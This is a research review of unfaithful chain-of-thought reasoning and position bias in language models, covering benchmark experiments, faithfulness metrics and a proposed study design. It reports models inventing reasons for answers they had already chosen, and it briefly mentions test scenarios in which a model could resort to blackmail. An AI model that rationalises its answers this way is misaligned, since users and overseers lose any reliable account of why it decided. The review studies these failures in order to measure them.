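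In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts and could point out that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those 126, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

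The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Some of the counted pairs probably arose by chance. When the researchers collected ten times as many answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of those models' unfaithful pairs still qualified.

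The models may have chosen an answer and then invented reasons for it, but the contradictions could also arise because a different wording led a model to recall different facts and so reach a different answer. In the typical model with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, 52% of those pairs changed the facts but not the argument, which recall might explain. Another 18% kept the same facts but changed the argument, which recall can't explain. Probes also detected traces of the leaning before the reasoning began. Arcuschin and colleagues consider rationalisation the likelier explanation but say they have not established causation.

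### Sound reasoning that depends on the order

A model can give an honest and correct argument that it would not have found if the options had been in a different order. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original research design and a version with a deliberate flaw. They often picked the original in one order but not in the other. If position bias alone caused this, the correct choices would be luck, and the models' explanations would usually miss the flaw.

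When the more capable models answered correctly in only one order, their explanations for the correct answer identified the flaw more than 86% of the time. The rate was 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, despite its pronounced position bias, and 75.7% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Another language model graded these explanations, but it wasn't given the ones from the order in which the answer was wrong. The audit therefore can't show whether the models overlooked the flaw in that order or noticed it and chose the flawed design anyway.

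Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several models were less confident and wrote longer reasoning when the original design came second. In a crossed experiment, an order that helps the model find a sound argument would produce a chain effect, but so would a preference that the model forms first and justifies afterwards. Researchers therefore have to read the chains, or check the claims in them, before they call a large chain effect rationalisation.

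*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) offers a simple way to sort such cases across a benchmark. It compares pairs of prompts from fairness tests by whether their answers agree before and after reasoning. For option order, the four groups would be:

| Before reasoning | After reasoning | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Orderings agree | Orderings agree | An early belief |
| Orderings disagree | Orderings agree | Deliberation |
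| Orderings disagree | Orderings disagree | Pure position bias or a justified preference |
| Orderings agree | Orderings disagree | An order effect that arose in the chain |

In the fairness tests, the gap in confidence between the two prompts grew towards its maximum when the final answers differed and stayed near zero when they matched. The study concludes that reasoning makes a model more confident in whichever answer it is already drifting towards. Some of the contrast between the two groups follows from the sorting, since pairs with different final answers must have a gap at the end. The steady growth before that point is more informative, because it means that high confidence at the end of a chain can't rule out a bias picked up earlier.

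### Correcting a score for letter preference

Lanham and colleagues measured how little a model relies on its reasoning by the share of questions it answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. A high share suggests that the model already had its answer before reasoning. But a model that always chooses D also gets a perfect score. In an example from the slides of Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, a model answers D to a percentage question under two orderings of the options, although D is the correct 7.2% in one and an incorrect 4.67% in the other.

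Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, proposed a correction:

corrected score = U / N

Here U is the original score, and N is the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter before and after a shuffle, answering without reasoning both times. A model that always answers D has U = 1 and N = 1, so its corrected score is 1. A model with a fixed belief about every question also has U = 1, but after a random shuffle its chosen answer keeps the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so N is about 0.25 and its corrected score is about 4. Only the corrected score distinguishes pure position bias from an early belief.

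Bentham and colleagues also tried giving the model one ordering without a chain and another with it. They tested three families of models on eight benchmarks. The results below are from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Same answer, same ordering | Same answer, different orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.8% | 75.2% |

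With one ordering, the tiny Pythia model's reasoning seemed to have almost no effect on its answers. With two orderings, its answers agreed about as often as expected from a fixed letter preference. Llama 2 70B's answers hardly depended on whether the ordering changed, so their agreement came from the content of the options.

The corrected score was strongly related to accuracy. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy explained 74.0% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% in the original score and 86.2% in the version with different orderings. Bentham and colleagues saw this as a reason to doubt that the score measures faithfulness at all.

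Much of the link between accuracy and the corrected score is arithmetic. Two correct answers to the same question must match, so a model that is usually right will usually give the same answer with and without reasoning. Llama 2 70B was right on about 77% of the questions in both conditions, so at least 54% of its answers must match. Accurate models also choose the same content after a shuffle, which lowers N and raises the corrected score. An accurate model can therefore score high even if its reasoning contributed to many of its answers.

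Another weakness of the version with different orderings is that it changes the order and adds the reasoning at the same time. The published data may also contain errors. Three FLAN-T5 models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters have results on ARC-Easy in the original order that are identical to two decimal places.

#### A test without wrong answers

Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) separated consistency from accuracy in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* by writing questions on which any option is correct. They then tested whether a model's belief stays consistent as the text continues. For example, one could ask for a number between 25 and 100 and offer 30, 41, 57 and 88. A model that picks 57 should then reason as if it had chosen 57. Because all four options are correct, skill at arithmetic can't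 make its answers agree.

In the researchers' tests, size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text improved consistency but also led to more logical failures. They conclude that consistent beliefs and consistent-looking text don't necessarily go together.

Questions whose options are all correct would also suit a study of option order, because knowledge of the answer can't mask a position preference. However, a model may arbitrarily prefer one option, such as 57, so choosing the same content in every ordering wouldn't be evidence of deliberation.

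### Does the starting belief predict the change?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a test that needs no answer key. If a careful reasoner expects to be more confident in 76 after further thought, it should already be more confident now. Its present belief should therefore not predict whether that belief will rise or fall. Over many questions, the researchers fit the line

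b_end − b_start = β₀ + M × b_start + error

where b_start and b_end are the model's beliefs before and after reasoning. The slope M is the Martingale Score. Careful reasoning should give a score near 0. A positive score means that beliefs which start high tend to rise further than beliefs which start low, which He and colleagues call entrenchment.

The tests covered six models, each given three sets of instructions, on forecasting questions, posts from a forum where people invite others to change their views, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for the forum and 0.086 for the papers. At a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.80 gains an average of 0.05 more in one step than one that starts at 0.30.

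Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, but the researchers found no such link for decisions about papers. Telling models to think critically only lowered the average score from 0.075 to 0.072. The three negative scores all came from paper decisions when models were told to stick to their initial view, where one would expect the most entrenchment.

He and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimate the belief it expressed. Two people rated a small sample, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72). But models often write cautiously at first and more firmly in a conclusion. If GPT-4o rated the same opinion at 0.6 early on and 0.8 at the end, the score would be positive without any failure to consider evidence.

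The choice of measure matters even more for belief trajectories. If beliefs are measured from completed chains, their average can't drift, so the score must be about zero for any model. The test can therefore be informative only with forced answers.

The same idea applies to orderings of a single question. In the table of four explanations, under justified preference, the probability of 76 rises by 0.42 when it starts at 0.55 and falls by 0.14 when it starts at 0.15. The slope of the change against the starting probability is (0.42 + 0.14)/(0.55 − 0.15) = 1.4, so the initial differences grow. For deliberation, the slope is −0.84, because the orderings start apart and end close together. Random error in the early readouts also lowers the slope, since an estimate that is too high by chance tends to fall later. So a negative slope is weaker evidence for deliberation than a positive slope is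 for a growing order effect.

### Agreement without reasoning

Suppose the readouts from different orderings disagree at first but end in agreement on 76, as we would expect from deliberation. The reasoning still may not have produced the answer. The model might have had the answer from the start, while its preferences for certain letters obscured it in the early readouts. In that case, the chain of thought might have helped only by stating the answer clearly enough to outweigh those preferences.

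In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single sequence. Their beliefs drift at first and then converge on stable probabilities, even though the sequence contains only answers and no arguments. A belief trajectory that settles is therefore not enough to establish that a model reasoned.

To test the reasoning, the researcher has to change it and see whether the answer follows. The controls of Ballon and colleagues replaced whole chains and showed that the content matters on average. Testing a particular step calls for a smaller change. In the list question, the decisive step is "But both ends count, so add 1." The researcher can prepare one version with the same meaning in other words and another in which the step supports 75, then read out each version under a balanced set of orderings. Two models might give these average probabilities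 for 76:

| Version of the step | Model that uses the step | Model that already knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same meaning, other words | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Changed to support 75 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

With the original text, each model could give the same answer in every ordering, so only changing the step distinguishes them. The test must also remove any later sentence that states the answer, because otherwise the model may copy the answer from there and the step will seem unimportant.

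Cox and colleagues made a similar change on yes-or-no tasks. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they replaced its chain of thought with either an ellipsis or a chain containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The models seldom changed their answers with the ellipsis and often kept them even after the misleading chain. On such questions, agreement across orderings would mostly reflect the model's prior knowledge.

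Neither outcome is conclusive by itself. A model that keeps its answer may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which is also a form of reasoning. If the model changes its answer, it has followed the text, but it might not have needed the text to answer correctly. The readouts at depth 0 help with this second case. If 76 had no lead there in the balanced average and the changed step moves the answer to 75, the step is much more likely to have produced the answer.

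The way a researcher edits a model's chain of thought affects the result. Macar and colleagues compared handwritten sentences with sentences sampled from the model, which they got by repeatedly sampling at the same point in the chain and keeping those with the desired meaning. In scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, the text that followed showed no reaction to the inserted sentence 24.5% of the time when it was handwritten and 11.4% when it was sampled. Handwritten sentences also had little effect on the final decision, while sampled ones could have a large effect. A clumsy edit might therefore make it seem that a model's reasoning doesn't affect its decision.

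Models can also restore a reasoning step after the researcher removes it. Forcing the model to answer immediately after the removal avoids this, but only measures what the model infers from the text so far. If the model continues reasoning instead, the researcher has to check each continuation and resample those that restore the step.

The effect of the changed step may depend on the order of the options. If the change lowers the probability of 76 to 0.10 when 76 is listed at B, C or D, but only to 0.60 when it is listed at A, the model was using both the argument and its preference for A. Reporting only the average of 0.23 would make it look as if the reasoning decided the answer, even though at A the preference was still strong enough to keep 76 the most likely answer.

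## Whether longer reasoning removes the effect of order

A preference for a particular option letter should matter less if a model works out the answer in its chain of thought. Reasoning does usually reduce position bias on exam questions, but it has sometimes made the bias worse on choices between investments and on questions about social groups.

### Moving the correct answer through MMLU

Li and colleagues put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. They tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. These models had no thinking mode or had it switched off, so any reasoning was prompted. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's highest and lowest accuracy across the four letters.

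| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct, five examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

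Without worked examples, reasoning narrowed the gap in six of the eight models, left it unchanged in GPT-5.2 and widened it in DeepSeek-V3.2. With five examples, it narrowed the gap in every model except GPT-5.2, whose gap rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points. The examples may have contributed to this increase, since their correct answers can fall on some letters more often than others.

The gaps were often larger in languages other than English, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English but 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's never exceeded 3.4. Li and colleagues report results for these other languages only with reasoning, so it is unclear whether reasoning narrowed the gaps.

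They also conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias. For multiple-choice questions, they base this on two models from one developer. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied less across the answer letters with thinking on. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even when it reasoned step by step without thinking mode, so there was little bias to remove. Its accuracy was also lower with thinking on, perhaps because it overthought simple questions.

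### What a small gap can mean

Even a model with no position bias would have a gap above zero unless all four of its noisy scores tied, because the gap is the highest score minus the lowest. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. As a rough estimate, if the four scores are independent and each has standard error s, chance alone would produce a gap that averages 2.06 × s and exceeds 3.63 × s only 5% of the time.

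| | English | Each other language |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per letter | 14,042 | 1,425 |
| Assumed accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Standard error, points | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| Average gap from chance | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 1.1 | 3.8 |

These figures are probably too high, because all four scores come from the same questions and tend to rise and fall together. DeepSeek-V4's gap of 1.5 points in English is therefore probably real, but its gaps of 1.6 to 3.4 points in other languages could be chance. GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese is too large to be chance.

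Longer reasoning can also narrow the gap without weakening the model's preference for a letter. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly whatever the order of the options. On the rest, it picks A half the time and each of the other three letters a sixth of the time. Its accuracy is then 0.20 × (1/2 − 1/6), or 6.7 points, higher when the correct answer is at A than when it is elsewhere. If reasoning raises the 80% to 95%, this gap falls to 1.7 points, although the model still picks A half the time on the remaining questions. That bias would remain on questions that reasoning doesn't help the model answer.

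### Shuffling a law school admission test

Ku tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 five-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each model answered the questions with the options in their published order and in one random shuffle, which was the same for every model. The table shows six of the eight models.

| Model | Accuracy, published order | Accuracy, shuffled | Right only in published order | Right only when shuffled |
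|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 |

Ku used McNemar's test, which depends only on the questions in the last two columns. If shuffling has no effect on accuracy, those questions should split about evenly between the columns. They did for every model, so no change in accuracy was significant.

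Ku's equivalence tests, with a margin of 2 percentage points, are a stricter check. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three tests, and the two small distilled models failed all three. The 7B model's accuracy, for example, rose by only 0.8 points, but 308 questions changed between right and wrong, so the standard error is √308/1,037, or 1.7 points. The 90% interval used in such a test therefore runs from −2.0 to 3.6 points, and its upper end exceeds the margin.

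A model whose answers depend entirely on position would produce an even split, though Ku takes the even split in the small models as a sign that their answers were random rather than driven by position. If the correct answers are spread evenly over five letters, a model that always answers A gets about 207 questions right in each order. Only about 41 of them are the same questions, so about 166 are right only in the published order and about 166 only in the shuffled one. McNemar's test compares these two counts, so it would not detect the bias.

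The letter counts are better evidence. Ku found that no model's choices differed significantly from an even spread over the five letters, which rules out a strong overall preference. Random variation was also large in the small models. When the 7B model answered each question five times with the options in the published order, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the questions. The leading models did so on about 90% or more.

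The leading models made so few errors that position bias would be hard to detect. GPT-5 missed about 12 of the 1,037 questions. *Bits or permutations?* cites an experiment by Tamba in which position bias was statistically detectable only in models with roughly 60% to 95% accuracy. Five of Ku's eight models were above that range and one was below it.

The experiment also doesn't show that reasoning made the models stable. Ku switched off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy to about 95%, but didn't shuffle the options in that condition, so these models might be just as stable when they answer directly.

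*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) gives contrary evidence for two of the same models, citing earlier work in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4% to 6% on medical questions after the options were shuffled. It describes a test that reorders only the wrong options and keeps the correct one constant. If the correct answer kept its letter, a fixed letter preference wouldn't explain a consistent loss. The models may have been affected by the neighbouring options, or they may have seen the questions in their published order during training.

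### Choices between investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models chose between two investments, each described by its expected return and its risk. Every pair appeared in both orders. The position bias is the average of the log-odds of A in the two orders:

bias = (log-odds of A in order 1 + log-odds of A in order 2)/2

A preference for one of the investments cancels in this average. What remains is the preference for the letter "A" or the first place.

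Reasoning increased the size of this bias in all four models tested with a chain of thought. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63, which would raise the probability of choosing A from 54% to 93% between two investments that the model would otherwise choose equally often.

Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the investments, so a larger bias might not have affected their choices more. One can check this by dividing each bias by the estimated weight of expected return in the same model's choices, which gives roughly how many percentage points of extra return would offset the bias if risk stayed the same.

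| Model | Bias, direct | Bias, reasoning | Offsetting return, direct | Offsetting return, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Position became more important relative to return in all four models. The options' returns ranged from 2% to 18%, so a bias equal to 14.4 percentage points of return covers most of that range.

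These estimates have no standard errors, and an average of log-odds is sensitive to extreme values. A chain that ends by naming an option can give that option's letter a probability near 1, so a minority of pairs could produce much of the increase. The direction of the bias in Qwen3 8B, which reversed with reasoning, also depends on the pairs. When the researchers drew pairs of investments at random instead of using their main set, the model's bias was about −0.99 without any reasoning.

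In a larger experiment on a different kind of task, a model's answers depended more on order when it reasoned. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) used BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias, and asked each question twice with two answer options swapped. The nine-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 40% to 67% of the questions with thinking on, depending on the category, and on 18% to 27% with thinking off. The difference was significant in every category.

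### Comparing research designs

Order can also affect how models with long reasoning judge quality. In *Tampered ML*, models compared original research designs with flawed copies in 1,858 pairs, each shown in both orders.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of all presentations but chose it in both orders for 43% of pairs. It was therefore right in exactly one order for 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of pairs. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in exactly one order for about 14% of pairs.

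Random errors alone could produce a figure as high as Opus 4.6's. A model with a 66% chance of being right each time, whatever the order, would be right exactly once in 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 45% of pairs. The evidence for an order effect is that the errors were lopsided. When a model was right only once, the original had often come first. The benchmark leaves out pairs that a group of models had already solved in both orders, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary pairs.

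Across 19 models, the model was right in only one order in 8,781 cases. In 85.5% of these, its reasoning for the correct choice identified the planted flaw. In those cases the model could find the flaw, but it missed it or gave it too little weight when the order changed.

On 896 difficult pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in both orders more often when the question was more specific. The researchers told the models that one design contained a flaw and asked them to find it. Naming the type of flaw helped further.

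More reasoning effort also raised the share of pairs that models got right in both orders, with diminishing returns. That could reflect better judgement rather than less order dependence. For example, if a model's accuracy per presentation rose from 66% to 76%, and its accuracy in both orders from 43% to 53%, it would get 46% of pairs right in only one order, the same share as before.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) measured consistency more directly, in models that compare two written responses. Thinking made their verdicts more consistent under every bias tested, including position bias. On a set of difficult conversations, thinking raised consistency by 5 to 12 points, depending on the bias.

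### Other biases and the amount of reasoning

To learn whether longer reasoning reduces a bias, researchers have to vary how much a model reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did this for six biases known from human psychology, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The experiment didn't test option order, so it shows only whether reasoning reduces the effect of other irrelevant influences.

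Kraishan gave seven models from four families 30 decision scenarios, each with and without the feature meant to cause a bias, and measured how far the feature moved the answer as a share of the answer scale. The shift was 0.031 larger in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts, with a 95% interval of −0.010 to 0.074. It did not reliably shrink in any model as the reasoning grew longer. Because the measure ignores the direction of the shift, random variation can only increase it, as with the gap between letters on MMLU.

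The models also varied the length of their reasoning much less than Kraishan requested. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 and GPT-5.1 used 118. DeepSeek-R1 used nearly 1,200 when the limit was zero. An experiment on option order should therefore record how many tokens each model used as well as the limit.

The easier method, comparing the long and short chains that a model happens to write, can mislead. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' values influence their numerical estimates. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the unwelcome side of a threshold, so that first estimate could explain both the extra reasoning and the lower bias. Option order could cause the same problem, since several models in *Tampered ML* reasoned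 for longer when the original design came second.

### Answers to work out and options to weigh

These results might be compatible if reasoning reduces position bias when it can establish an answer, but reduces it less when the options are close or the choice is a matter of preference. In a calculation, the reasoning produces a result that can outweigh a preference for a letter. When a model chooses between two reasonable investments, it can find arguments for both, and a slight initial preference for the first could determine which arguments it develops.

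Qwen3-8B allows the most direct comparison because two of the experiments tested it. With reasoning, its gap on MMLU narrowed from 6.6 to 5.0 points, while its position bias on investments grew and changed direction. A difference between models can't explain that contrast, though the two experiments measured bias differently.

There is stronger evidence that position matters more when options are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* sorted pairs of investments into three groups and counted how often a model picked the same place in both orders, so that position decided the choice. Seven models answered without reasoning:

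| Pair of investments | Position decided the choice |
|---|---|
| One had a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One had a higher return but higher risk | 14% |
| Both had equal estimated value to the model | 42% |

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged which of two texts would be easier for students. Their verdicts changed with the order mostly when teachers had ranked the two texts close together. On multiple-choice questions, too, a model's flip rate tracks how uncertain its answers are, according to a summary of earlier work in *Bits or permutations?*

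None of this shows that reasoning fails to help with close options. The three groups of investments came from models that answered directly, and the researchers didn't break down the results with reasoning in the same way. If reasoning mainly makes models more confident, as *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* concludes, it could help or harm depending on whether the evidence in the reasoning chain is biased.

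Reasoning does not always remove the effect of order on questions with right answers, and it can reduce the effect on matters of judgement. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on MMLU questions in Chinese while reasoning, and thinking roughly doubled the rate of changed answers on BBQ. But when models judged two written responses against each other, thinking made their verdicts more consistent.

Model size could instead explain why reasoning sometimes increases position bias. Apart from GPT-5.2 with worked examples, the clear cases come from models with nine billion parameters or fewer. Small models may reason too poorly to overcome a preference for certain positions, whatever the task.

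### An experiment to separate the explanations

Existing studies do not separate whether a question has a right answer from how close the options seem before the model reasons. An experiment could vary the two independently.

| | One option clearly ahead before reasoning | Options close before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Has a right answer | A sum the model knows by heart | Whether the list from 25 to 100 has 75 or 76 numbers |
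| Matter of preference | An investment with a far higher return and slightly more risk | Two investments of equal estimated value |

The right-hand column matters most, because position has little influence when the model clearly favors one option. The researcher would first have the model answer each question in every order without reasoning, and keep only the questions where the average log-odds between the two options are near zero. The two options would then start out equally close in both groups.

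Each model would answer these questions at several levels of reasoning effort, in a balanced set of orderings, with repeated calls for each ordering. The experiment would measure how much more often answers differ between orderings than between identical calls. If the proposed explanation is right, reasoning should reduce this excess for questions with right answers, but not for matters of preference. If the excess falls equally in both groups, whether a question has a right answer does not explain the reduction. If the excess falls in large models and rises in small ones for both groups, model size is the better explanation.

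With 1,000 questions in each group, the experiment could detect a difference of 5 percentage points between the groups if reasoning changes whether the answer depends on order for 20% of questions. The standard error of the change in each group would then be at most √(0.20/1,000), or 1.4 points, and that of the difference between the groups at most 2.0. Noise between identical calls would increase the number of questions needed. Getting a final answer from each chain of reasoning under the other orders as well would show whether any remaining effect arose during the reasoning or when the model chose a letter.
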